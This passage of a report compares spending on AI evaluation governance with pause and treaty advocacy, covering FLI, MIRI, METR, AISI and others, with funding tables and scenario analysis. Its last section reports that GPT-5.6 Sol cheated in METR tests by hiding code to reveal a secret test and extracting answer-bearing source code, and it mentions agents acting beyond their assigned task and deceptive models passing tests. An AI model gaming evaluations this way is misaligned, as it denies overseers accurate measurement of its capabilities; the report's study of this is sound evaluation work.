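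That leaves $19.5 million for FLI's direct work. FLI publishes an AI Safety Index, which grades companies' safety practices, and lobbies for general AI rules. It is also helping Florida's state agencies train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companion apps. Its case against superintelligence includes both an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition and a study in which its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, argues that superintelligent agents would take power from the people who built them.

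The accounts don't separate these programmes, so the whole $19.5 million counts as mixed money under this comparison's rules. The table gives a narrower estimate. The low estimate assumes that FLI campaigned for a halt only in the last quarter of the year, after the statement appeared, and that a tenth of its payroll went on this work. The high estimate counts all marketing and half of the other direct costs.

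| FLI's costs in 2025 | Amount | Low estimate for a halt | High estimate for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | $5.79 million | $1.45 million | $5.79 million |
| Payroll | $5.02 million | $0.50 million | $2.51 million |
| Other direct costs | $8.65 million | None | $4.33 million |
| Grants to charities | $26.72 million | None | None |
| Total | $46.19 million | $1.95 million (4%) | $12.63 million (27%) |

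FLI had more than 35 full-time staff in early 2026, so the same assumptions would put between about 4 and 18 of them on halting superintelligence. The true figures are probably nearer the middle of both ranges, because the low estimate leaves out the months of preparation such a campaign needs, and the high estimate leaves no marketing money for the safety index or general regulation. If some of the unnamed grants paid for halt campaigns that publish no accounts, neither estimate includes that money.

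FLI spends little of its money on formal lobbying in Washington. By March 2026 it had disclosed a total of about $450,000 in US lobbying, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. It relies much more on public statements and advertising.

### The superintelligence statement and the 2026 advertisements

The October 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It had more than 15,000 signatures on 22 October, according to a Future of Life Institute newsletter, and about 134,000 by June 2026. Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

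FLI hasn't published what the statement cost. Its entire marketing budget for 2025 would come to $43 per signature, so the actual cost per signature is probably well below that. FLI checks email addresses and filters out duplicates, so the total is a fairly reliable count of people. It is less useful as a measure of political pressure, because the signatures come from many countries and signing online takes much less effort than visiting a legislator.

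The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a supporter, said in a Future of Life Institute press release that the demand was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. The statement does set conditions for lifting the prohibition, which makes its demand weaker than a permanent ban. But like the pause in the Sanders and Casar bills, the prohibition would come before any test, so the statement still counts as pause advocacy.

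FLI's main advertising campaign of early 2026, "Protect What's Human", called instead for "common-sense safety standards" and appealed to worries about jobs, children and human dignity. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced that FLI could spend up to $8 million on the campaign, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026) put North Carolina's share at $1.2 million.

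If FLI spends the full $8 million on this campaign, the campaign will cost more than all of FLI's marketing did in 2025. FLI's budget could therefore grow again in 2026 while the share spent on advocating a halt falls. The campaign may help a later push for a ban by making voters more worried about AI, but a state legislator who responded to the advertisements would probably propose rules for chatbots or safety testing.

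### Evitable and Humans in Control

Two newer groups, Evitable and Humans in Control (HIC), have published too little about their finances to change the totals. Evitable wants to end the race to build superintelligence. It received $100,000 from FLI, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Its founder has testified to the Canadian Parliament and spoken on a Capitol Hill panel hosted by Bernie Sanders. Evitable also tracks local opposition to data centres and AI's place in elections, which could attract people who oppose a data centre near their homes but have never thought about extinction.

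Vael Gates founded HIC in January 2026 to build an American grassroots movement. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as executive director in August. Volunteers are supposed to do most of the work. HIC's paid organisers train volunteer leaders, who recruit their own teams.

HIC is focusing first on the 2028 presidential election. It is building groups in states that are likely to vote early in the primaries, where volunteers can question candidates who haven't yet settled their views on AI. HIC hopes the winner will take serious action in early 2029. In the long term, it wants a verifiable international agreement under which nobody could develop superintelligence without strong scientific evidence that people could control it. FLI's statement is similar but also requires public consent.

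HIC's main weakness is its schedule, because an agreement negotiated after 2029 could come too late if AI keeps advancing at its recent pace. HIC also says it is too early to tell whether its volunteers will stay and lead teams without close help from staff. Unlike METR, it accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but not from those companies' founders or top executives.

| Organisation | Published figure | Type of figure | Annual amount counted |
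|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | About $7.1 million spent in 2025 | Self-reported | $7.1 million |
| FLI | $46.2 million spent in 2025 | Audited; share for a halt estimated | $2.0–12.6 million |
| FLI's 2026 advertisements | Up to $8 million | Upper limit for a campaign on regulation | Not counted |
| Evitable | $100,000 from FLI | Award with no known term | Not counted |
| HIC | None | None | Not counted |

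### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Some of the most widely reported calls to slow AI in 2026 came from AI company employees, who needed almost no campaign staff. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

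In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs worried that AI systems would take over much of AI research and speed it up until nobody could understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and no tools yet exist for slowing everyone at once. The letter, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

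The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. It asks for the ability to slow down and leaves open when, or whether, anyone should use it. In a similarly cautious endorsement, OpenAI said it expected that the world might need to slow AI progress "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

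The tools would still be useful to supporters of a ban, because a treaty would need similar ones to verify compliance. A government that paid for them would remove one practical objection to a treaty, even if it did not intend to sign one.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow improvements in AI capabilities now because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what agents could do beyond their assigned task. He thought more capable misaligned agents might, within six to twelve months, create lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

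According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei believed that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this coordination would need government support, because the law restricts agreements between competitors. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

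Amodei's plan would let companies keep training better models, whereas MIRI's agreement would stop them at a fixed limit. MIRI also wants China to help lead the coalition from the beginning, while Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and prevent it from overtaking the United States during a slowdown. His plan could therefore start without China's consent, but it would leave a powerful competitor outside the initial limits, which companies could use as a reason to speed up again.

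State lawmakers took up the idea almost at once. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They asked the companies to act voluntarily, presumably because no state can set the pace of AI development for the whole industry.

By November, Amodei (2026) had set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described the steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. He presented his five central elements as a minimum and opposed a broad federal override of state laws, as thezvi noted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

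Amodei and supporters of a ban disagree largely about whether careful companies can make superintelligence safe. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices and could be very small if they choose well. Thezvi doubts this and considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks the company's example does too little good to justify its part in the race. MIRI expects superintelligence built with anything like present techniques to kill everyone, however careful its developer is.

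## The totals compared

Evaluation-based governance has about $122 million a year in spending and budgets, compared with about $18.5 million for pause and treaty advocacy, a ratio of 6.6 to 1. Governments supply about 91% of the evaluation money, and Britain alone supplies about 76%. Excluding government money, advocacy groups appear to outspend the evaluators and think tanks, but reclassifying one organisation can reverse that result.

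### The combined table

The table covers every organisation with an annual figure. If a figure is uncertain, its range is in brackets. Where only part of an organisation's budget counts, the main figure is the midpoint of the range. AISI's main figure is its whole planned budget, and its low figure excludes the entire Alignment Project. Staff numbers are mostly headcounts, because few of these organisations publish full-time equivalents.

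| Organisation | Year | Annual spending ($ million) | Staff | Quality of the spending figure | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025–26 | 93.2 (56.7–93.2) | Over 100 technical staff | Self-reported plan | Evaluation |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | 10.0 (10.0–15.0) | About 30, estimated | Government allocation | Evaluation |
| Canada's institute | Five-year average | 7.2 | No figure | Government commitment | Evaluation |
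| India's institute | Five-year average | 0.5 (0–0.5) | No figure | Upper limit | Evaluation |
| METR | 2024 | 8.2 | About 35 in 2026 | Self-reported | Evaluation |
| GovAI, evaluation share | 2025 | 3.2 (2.5–3.8) | 11 (8–13) | Estimated share of a self-reported total | Evaluation |
| ControlAI | 2025 | 3.6 (1.4–6.3) | 12 (9–15) | Estimated | Advocacy |
| PauseAI | 2026 | 0.3 | 6 (4–8), estimated | Estimated | Advocacy |
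| PauseAI US | 2024 | 0.25 | 3 in 2026 | Self-reported | Advocacy |
| MIRI | 2025 | 7.1 | 19, estimated | Self-reported | Advocacy |
| FLI, share for a halt | 2025 | 7.3 (2.0–12.6) | 11 (4–18) | Estimated share of an audited total | Advocacy |

The estimate of 19 staff at MIRI is based on its projected staff costs for 2026, which were $2.0 million for outreach, $2.1 million for research and $1.3 million for operations. Its communications team has about seven people. If everyone costs the same, the other two budgets would pay for about seven researchers and five operations staff. The estimate of six staff at PauseAI assumes three national organisers besides the chief executive and two directors.

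ControlAI's $3.6 million is the weakest figure in the narrowest comparison, but two indirect checks suggest that it is about right. PauseAI's chief executive put ControlAI's budget at about ten times his own, which would be $3 million. In the comments on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a version of ControlAI's plan posted on the forum LessWrong, a reply on ControlAI's behalf claimed that the organization could grow about a hundredfold. The plan describes uses for budgets of $500 million to $1 billion, so growth on that scale would imply a current budget of $5 million to $10 million. The remark was loose, so it is only a reason to suspect that $3.6 million is slightly low.

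### Three definitions of the ratio

The narrow definition compares third-party evaluators with the three groups that campaign most directly for a pause or a ban. The middle definition adds safety institutes and MIRI, and the wide one also includes GovAI's work on evaluation and FLI's work on halting superintelligence. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Definition | Evaluation | Advocacy | Ratio |
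|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | METR 8.2 | ControlAI 3.6 + PauseAI 0.3 + PauseAI US 0.25 = 4.15 | 2.0 to 1 |
| Middle | 8.2 + AISI 93.2 + CAISI 10.0 + Canada 7.2 + India 0.5 = 119.1 | 4.15 + MIRI 7.1 = 11.25 | 10.6 to 1 |
| Wide | 119.1 + GovAI 3.2 = 122.3 | 11.25 + FLI 7.3 = 18.55 | 6.6 to 1 |

The narrow ratio is the least reliable because it leaves out Apollo Research and includes only one evaluator, METR. METR's only tax return on ProPublica is also a year older than the estimate for ControlAI. If METR spent the $15 million it thought it could use in 2026, the ratio would be 3.6 to 1. Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, could also be included. It spent $1.5 million in one year, according to a filing on Siviq, and adding that to the original figures would raise the ratio to 2.3 to 1.

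Including PauseAI UK makes almost no difference to the comparison. *One Year of PauseAI UK* gives its costs as £100,000 a year. At that rate, its costs for the second half of 2026, which PauseAI no longer covers, would add about $68,000 to the advocacy total.

Adding the safety institutes makes the evaluation total more than 14 times as large, while adding MIRI makes the advocacy total less than three times as large. The ratio of evaluation to advocacy then falls under the wide definition, because FLI's campaign for a halt probably costs more than twice as much as GovAI's work on evaluation.

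### How far the ratio moves

The estimates above could all be wrong in the same direction. The second row of the next table pairs the lowest evaluation figures with the highest advocacy figures, and the third row pairs the highest evaluation figures with the lowest advocacy figures. The last three rows keep the main estimates but change what is included.

| Test | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
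| Main estimates | 2.0 | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| Lowest evaluation, highest advocacy | 1.2 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| Highest evaluation, lowest advocacy | 4.2 | 13.7 | 11.6 |
| No government money | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| All of FLI's direct work counted as advocacy | Not affected | Not affected | 4.0 |
| All of FLI's direct work counted as evaluation | Not affected | Not affected | 12.6 |

Under the wide definition, the evaluation total ranges from $84.6 million (METR 8.2, AISI 56.7, CAISI 10.0, Canada 7.2 and GovAI 2.5) to $127.9 million, and the advocacy total ranges from $11.05 million to $26.55 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the figures for AISI, ControlAI and FLI.

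The rule for mixed money puts all $19.5 million of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) direct work on one side at a time. Counting it as advocacy gives $122.3 million for evaluation and $30.75 million for advocacy, while counting it as evaluation gives $141.8 million and $11.25 million. Neither split is realistic, since FLI both campaigns for a halt and lobbies for general AI rules. FLI's accounts could also miss some of its advocacy, because they don't cover spending by the seven related non-profits it names, including Future of Life Action and Research.

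Evaluation receives more money than advocacy even when all the assumptions that favour advocacy are combined. With the lowest evaluation figures, the highest figures for the other advocacy groups and all of FLI's direct work counted as advocacy, evaluation leads by 2.5 to 1. On the main estimates, it would still lead by 2.1 to 1 if FLI's entire $46.2 million budget, including its grants to universities and journalists, counted as advocacy. Any ratio between about 2.5 and 13 to 1 is defensible once government money is included.

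Without Britain's AISI, the evaluation total under the wide definition falls to $29.1 million, which is still 1.6 times the advocacy total. But if the other estimates also favour advocacy, the two totals are almost equal. One government's spending decision could therefore remove most of evaluation's lead.

The comparison between private organisations is much less certain. Removing the safety institutes leaves $11.4 million for METR and GovAI and $18.55 million for advocacy, which would put advocacy ahead by about 1.6 to 1. Reclassifying FLI's direct work as evaluation would put evaluation ahead by 2.7 to 1. Epoch AI is in neither total, but including its $22.7 million grant as one year's money would also put evaluation ahead, by 1.8 to 1.

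The table also understates private funding for evaluations because it leaves out large awards without a known term. These include the $71 million that donors promised METR, RAND's share of the Canary award and the more than $30 million reported in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Some of this money is for other technical work, and organisations will spend some of it in later years, but some is probably paying for evaluations now. The totals therefore don't show that private donors prefer advocacy.

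### Why the staff ratio is smaller

The two sides are closer in staff than in money. The next table applies the same definitions to the staff estimates.

| Definition | Evaluation staff | Advocacy staff | Staff ratio | Money ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | METR 35 | ControlAI 12 + PauseAI 6 + PauseAI US 3 = 21 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Middle | 35 + AISI 100 + CAISI 30 = 165 | 21 + MIRI 19 = 40 | 4.1 | 10.6 |
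| Wide | 165 + GovAI 11 = 176 | 40 + FLI 11 = 51 | 3.5 | 6.6 |

Across the staff ranges, the ratio of evaluation staff to advocacy staff is between 1.3 and 2.2 to 1 under the narrow definition and between 2.7 and 4.6 to 1 under the wide one. These ratios almost certainly understate evaluation staff, because AISI publishes only its technical headcount and the table has no figures for Canada's and India's institutes. Adding the staff of about 30 that South Korea planned would raise the wide ratio to 4.0. Adding everyone at the EU AI Office instead would raise it to 5.9, but that would count lawyers and industrial policy officials as if they all worked on safety tests.

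Differences in pay and other costs explain much of the remaining gap. AISI's planned budget is more than $900,000 per technical employee, partly because it also covers other staff, computing and grants. PauseAI spends about $50,000 for each of its estimated six employees.

Totals for money and paid staff leave out the work of volunteers, which is most of what PauseAI has. In a December appeal, PauseAI sought €21,000 (about $24,000) to pay at least ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026. Forethought spends that much on about four weeks of one employee's time. Ten volunteers each working one day a week would provide as much labour as two full-time employees.

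No one publishes total volunteer hours, but a modest amount could change the narrow staff ratio. If 400 people each gave two hours a week, they would add the equivalent of 20 full-time employees. That would almost double the advocacy side's labour and bring it above METR's. However, volunteers are harder to direct than employees, and an hour spent sending emails can't replace an hour of work by someone who knows how to brief a minister.

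The results of volunteer work vary widely. On its donation page, PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails, which its three employees could hardly have managed alone. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails to politicians, but lgonza and a co-author estimate that these led directly to only five to ten signatures on its campaign statement. ControlAI's three parliamentary staff persuaded far more legislators through briefings.

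Borrowed computing has the opposite effect, because evaluators use it without it appearing in their spending or staff numbers. If METR's free tokens were worth $600,000, the size of Epoch's computing grant, the narrow money ratio would rise only from 2.0 to 2.1. AISI's access to national supercomputers may matter more, but the government doesn't publish how much time AISI uses on them.

Advocates get some free resources too. If half of ControlAI's 200 million views were unpaid, buying those 100 million at YouTube's average price would have cost about $0.9 million. PauseAI, which has a budget of $300,000, could get up to $120,000 a year from Google's advertising grant. These amounts are small compared with the value of a government laboratory's computing, but they matter to organisations of this size.

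### Growth since 2023

The published figures are not enough to calculate a growth rate since 2023 for the whole comparison, because AISI, METR and ControlAI have none earlier than those in the table. PauseAI's first accounts will cover almost two years together, so they won't show annual growth in spending either.

Figures for both 2024 and 2025 are available for a few organisations. CAISI's allocation stayed at $10 million, while GovAI's spending almost doubled. If GovAI spent the same share on evaluation in both years, the two organisations' combined evaluation spending rose from about $11.6 million to $13.2 million, or 14%. MIRI's spending rose from $6.5 million to $7.1 million, or 9%. The difference is too small to show that either side was growing faster, and CAISI and GovAI account for only about a tenth of the evaluation total, while MIRI accounts for about two-fifths of the advocacy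 total.

FLI could change that conclusion, because its total spending more than doubled. But without a matching estimate of what it spent in 2024 on advocating a halt, nobody can calculate how fast that work grew. It probably grew a great deal, because FLI published its statement calling for a prohibition in October 2025.

MIRI also shows why total budgets can hide the growth of advocacy. It spent less in 2025 than the $7.7 million it spent in 2020, when its team was largest, but in 2020 it was still working mainly on technical alignment.

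MIRI can now afford to expand. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, both given after the fundraiser ended. With the fundraiser's $3.4 million and the $10 million MIRI expected to have at the end of 2025, this comes to about $26 million, enough for more than three years at its projected 2026 spending of $8 million. Its upper projection for 2026, above $10 million, now looks affordable too.

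These donations aren't annual spending, so they don't affect the ratios. They do suggest that Moskovitz funds more than technical research. His gift to MIRI is about twelve times the total PauseAI had received by December 2025. MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, and the new donations should free its staff for other work.

Evaluation may grow faster in 2026, but that depends heavily on the British government. If everything else stays the same and AISI gets only the average of £60 million a year from its original settlement, the wide ratio will fall to 5.9 to 1. If AISI receives the additional £120 million over three years, the ratio will rise to 8.8 to 1. The gap would widen further if Congress approved the $28 million requested for CAISI.

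### Industry's money in American politics

AI companies and their supporters have promised to spend much more on American politics than campaigners for a pause or a treaty spend worldwide. In March 2026, a former White House aide launched the Innovation Council with a $100 million plan to promote the Trump administration's AI agenda in that year's midterm elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). Another group, backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pledged more than $100 million to support industry-friendly candidates.

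The two pledges total at least $200 million, almost 11 times the wide estimate for advocacy and 1.6 times the wide estimate for evaluation. But they are plans for one election campaign, and neither figure shows what the group actually spent. A fair comparison also has to account for purpose, since AISI's budget pays for testing models and can't be used to support an American candidate.

Supporters of regulation also had at least one well-funded group in the midterms. Public First Action, which advocates AI safeguards and runs several political action committees, had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The group's organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against industry spending. The money isn't evidence of support for a pause.

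The next table separates promises and money raised from official records.

| Group and purpose | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation Council, 2026 midterms | $100 million | Plan |
| Group backed by Andreessen and Brockman, 2026 midterms | Over $100 million | Pledge |
| Public First Action, AI safeguards | Over $80 million | Money raised by 30 June 2026 |
| FLI, "Protect What's Human" advertisements | Up to $8 million | Maximum planned spending |
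| FLI, US lobbying | About $450,000 | Disclosed total to March 2026 |
| ControlAI's US arm, German lobbying | €0 | Reported spending for February–December 2025 |

Lobbying records can miss a great deal. ControlAI's US arm reported no spending or staff time on German lobbying in 2025, according to Lobbyregister, yet ControlAI has been briefing German legislators. The British company may have done this work, or it may have taken place after the period reported. The records also omit advertising, research and most public campaigning, so they can't replace an organisation's accounts.

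In its LessWrong comments, ControlAI put the industry's lobbying at hundreds of millions of dollars, and possibly much more if marketing is included. It argued that a campaign as small as its own could grow a hundredfold, while the industry would need about $10 billion to do the same. This is a good reason to expect that campaigners can close the funding gap more easily than the industry can widen it, but the industry already has so much more money that it doesn't need to grow a hundredfold to keep its lead.

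### Access to British ministers

In Britain, industry's advantage is easier to measure in meetings than in spending. The lgonza post counts at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI, based on the government's published lists for all departments.

DSIT accounted for 314 of the meetings, or about five a week. Google and Google DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 for all non-industry groups combined. According to the post, 12 AI organisations had also hired outside lobbying firms, and some had hired several at once.

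These numbers don't include informal conversations and meetings with ministers' special advisers. ControlAI's meetings were mostly with ordinary MPs and peers, though they included a briefing for the prime minister's office.

A meeting doesn't prove influence either. Ministers need to speak to companies about investment, public services and regulation, and the post acknowledges that such meetings are part of their job. Its authors have ties to ControlAI, which is a reason to be cautious about how they classified the organisations, but the underlying lists are official, so others can check the count.

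The 530 meetings are a poor measure of evaluators' access, because AISI is part of the government. Its director can advise ministers without appearing in a list of outside visitors, while a campaign group has to ask for a meeting. AI companies' meetings can cover investment and jobs as well as safety.

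## Which alignment difficulty scenarios the spending covers

About 87% of the $140.9 million a year under the wide definition pays for evaluation, which can help only if danger produces measurable signs before it is too late. The other 13% pays for campaigns that could in principle win a halt without any test result, though a frightening event would make that much easier. The split is only weak evidence that funders think a sudden, uncontrollable danger is unlikely, because very different beliefs could produce the same budgets.

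### Six scenarios

The table combines the three levels of alignment difficulty with whether there is a warning sign. It treats a slow failure that people notice but can no longer reverse as having no warning.

| Alignment | Warning sign | What evaluation achieves | What pause and treaty advocacy achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Shows which models criminals could misuse, so developers can add safeguards | Little, since a pause would mostly delay benefits |
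| Easy | No | Misses some new kinds of misuse until they happen | Could prevent sudden misuse, but at a high cost |
| Intermediate | Yes | Shows which alignment methods fail while researchers can still fix them | Buys time for the research |
| Intermediate | No | May give false reassurance when a method fails | Buys time if the pause starts early |
| Hard | Yes | Supplies evidence for stopping, but can't make the system safe | Turns the evidence into a lasting halt |
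| Hard | No | Detects nothing and may encourage release | Could prevent disaster if governments agree without proof |

Evaluation is most valuable when alignment is of intermediate difficulty and failures are visible. Developers can then use test results to discard a method or delay a model, and researchers have a fair chance of catching up. Coefficient Giving's large alignment and control grants, which count as neither evaluation-based governance nor pause and treaty advocacy, are also most useful in this scenario. Evaluation is still useful if alignment is easy, because a model that reliably obeys its user is dangerous when the user wants to attack a power grid.

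If alignment is hard, the world needs to halt AI development for years, perhaps permanently. If warning signs appear first, evaluators could supply the evidence and campaigners the political pressure to act on it. If no warning signs appear, a clean test result could do harm by leading a company or a minister to believe that a deceptive model is safe. Campaigners could still prevent the disaster, but they would have to persuade several governments to make large sacrifices before anyone could show them the danger.

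### A toy calculation

Evaluation can prevent a disaster only if the danger is measurable in time, a test finds it, and someone acts on the result. For pause and treaty advocacy to work, governments have to agree in time, every country capable of building superintelligence has to join or be deterred, and inspectors have to be able to check compliance.

The numbers in the next table are invented. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps in its chain have succeeded, so multiplying the numbers in a chain gives the chance that every step succeeds when there is a real danger.

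| Toy assumption | Timely warning | Little warning |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is measurable in time | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A test finds it | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Someone acts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Evaluation succeeds** | **0.36** | **0.06** |
| Governments agree in time | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Capable countries join or are deterred | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inspectors can check compliance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Advocacy succeeds** | **0.05** | **0.0125** |

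With a timely warning, evaluation succeeds 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36). With little warning, it succeeds 6% of the time (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06). More money could probably improve the tests, but it can't produce early signs of a danger that gives none. Raising the chance of finding the danger from 0.4 to 0.8 would double the success rate with little warning from 6% to 12%.

Advocacy succeeds 5% of the time with a warning and about 1% without one. Miotti and colleagues estimate about 10%, but they assume a budget of $50 million, nearly three times what all the advocacy groups counted in the wide total spend.

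Evaluation has the higher chance in both columns, but it also costs 6.6 times as much. Dividing each chance by that side's current spending puts evaluation about 9% ahead per dollar with a warning, and advocacy about 37% ahead without one. Small changes to the invented numbers would reverse either result, so the calculation doesn't show which side deserves more money.

Advocacy could also lead to an unnecessary pause, a risk the table leaves out. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and an unnecessary pause would do 10, by slowing medical research and economic growth. If there is a 20% chance that only a pause would prevent the catastrophe, the expected benefit of achieving one is 12 units (0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10). The benefit falls to zero when that chance is about 9%. If an unnecessary pause does only 1 unit of harm, perhaps because governments can lift it quickly, the break-even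 point is about 1%.

But the campaign will probably fail. With a 5% chance of success, the expected benefit falls from 12 units to 0.6. If a failed campaign does half a unit of harm through wasted effort and political backlash, the 95% chance of failure subtracts 0.475, leaving only 0.125. Poor odds alone make a campaign less valuable, but not harmful. It becomes harmful if the pause itself does more harm than good, or if failed attempts do enough damage.

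### What a budget split can reveal

Suppose a funder wants to do as much good as possible with a fixed budget, spending x on evaluation and y on advocacy. The funder weights each by the probability of the scenarios where it would help and by how much good it would do there. The best split depends on these weights and on how quickly extra money becomes less effective.

With logarithmic returns, each doubling of a budget adds the same amount of good. The funder maximises w₁ ln x + w₂ ln y, where x and y are the two budgets and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. At the best split, the last dollar in each budget adds the same amount of good, so w₁/x = w₂/y and the budgets have the same ratio as the weights. A 50 to 1 split is therefore optimal only if the weights are also 50 to 1.

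With square-root returns, a side needs four times the money to do twice the good. The budget ratio is then the square of the weight ratio, so a 50 to 1 split implies weights of only about 7 to 1. The next table gives the weights implied by the actual budget ratios.

| Evaluation to advocacy | Weights with logarithmic returns | Weights with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 (example) | 50 to 1 | 7.1 to 1 |
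| 13 to 1 (high end of the defensible range) | 13 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |
| 6.6 to 1 (wide definition) | 6.6 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 2.5 to 1 (low end of the defensible range) | 2.5 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

If returns diminish even more slowly, small differences in weight produce large differences in spending. When the good done is proportional to the budget raised to the power 0.8, a 6.6 to 1 split implies weights of only about 1.5 to 1. With constant returns, the funder would give everything to whichever side looked even slightly better.

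Even exact weights wouldn't show what the funder believes about alignment. If evaluation and advocacy are equally effective in the scenarios that suit them, a 6.6 to 1 split in favor of evaluation implies a 13% probability for the scenarios where only advocacy helps under logarithmic returns, or 28% under square-root returns. But many funders doubt that a treaty campaign can succeed. If the funder thinks advocacy is only a quarter as effective, the probabilities rise to 38% and 61%. A funder could therefore believe that probably only a halt would save humanity and still give most of the money to evaluation.

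### Why the inference can fail

The calculation weights a dollar equally on both sides, but a dollar buys much less labour in a government laboratory than in a volunteer movement. This is partly why evaluation has a smaller lead in staff than in funding.

Higher prices alone don't justify a bigger budget. With logarithmic returns, the best split of the money doesn't depend on prices, and with square-root returns the more expensive side should get less. The more expensive side should get more when organisations need a minimum amount to function. If a useful testing institute costs at least $80 million and a useful campaign $10 million, a funder who values them equally and buys one of each will spend eight times as much on testing.

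The funders also don't share a budget. Governments supply most of the evaluation money, and the British Treasury weighed AISI against other public spending, not against ControlAI. If government money is excluded, advocacy appears to receive more than evaluation, and the same reasoning would suggest that private donors give more weight to a halt. That conclusion would be just as unreliable, because the private totals are incomplete.

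Individual donors respond to what others have already funded, so their gifts alone can mislead an observer about their beliefs. For example, a donor might think evaluation deserves four times as much money as advocacy. On the wide totals, advocacy would need about $12 million more a year to reach that ratio, so this donor should give only to advocacy until then.

Additional funding may also do less good per dollar than existing funding. METR says it is short of people rather than money, so another million dollars might add little testing this year. PauseAI was trying to raise enough to keep its central team, and a million dollars would more than triple its annual spending. Whether giving the money to PauseAI would be better value depends on how much a larger movement could achieve.

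### Whether tests can measure the danger in time

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same method. For example, it hid code in trial submissions to reveal a secret test and extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

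| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time human work. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust, partly because there were too few long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

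METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but an independent test is a weaker check than it first appears if interpreting it requires the developer's own numbers.

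Evaluators can build harder tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks by November. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are reassuring signs that models still lack some of the judgement needed for research. But when they presented the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also "getting harder to measure".

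Benchmarks can also exaggerate the danger. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour neat tasks with answers a computer can check, while real work is messier. He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, some alarming forecasts are wrong, and a government that acted on them could impose an unnecessary pause. His argument applies less to cyber attacks, because an attacker can often check automatically whether an attempt has worked.

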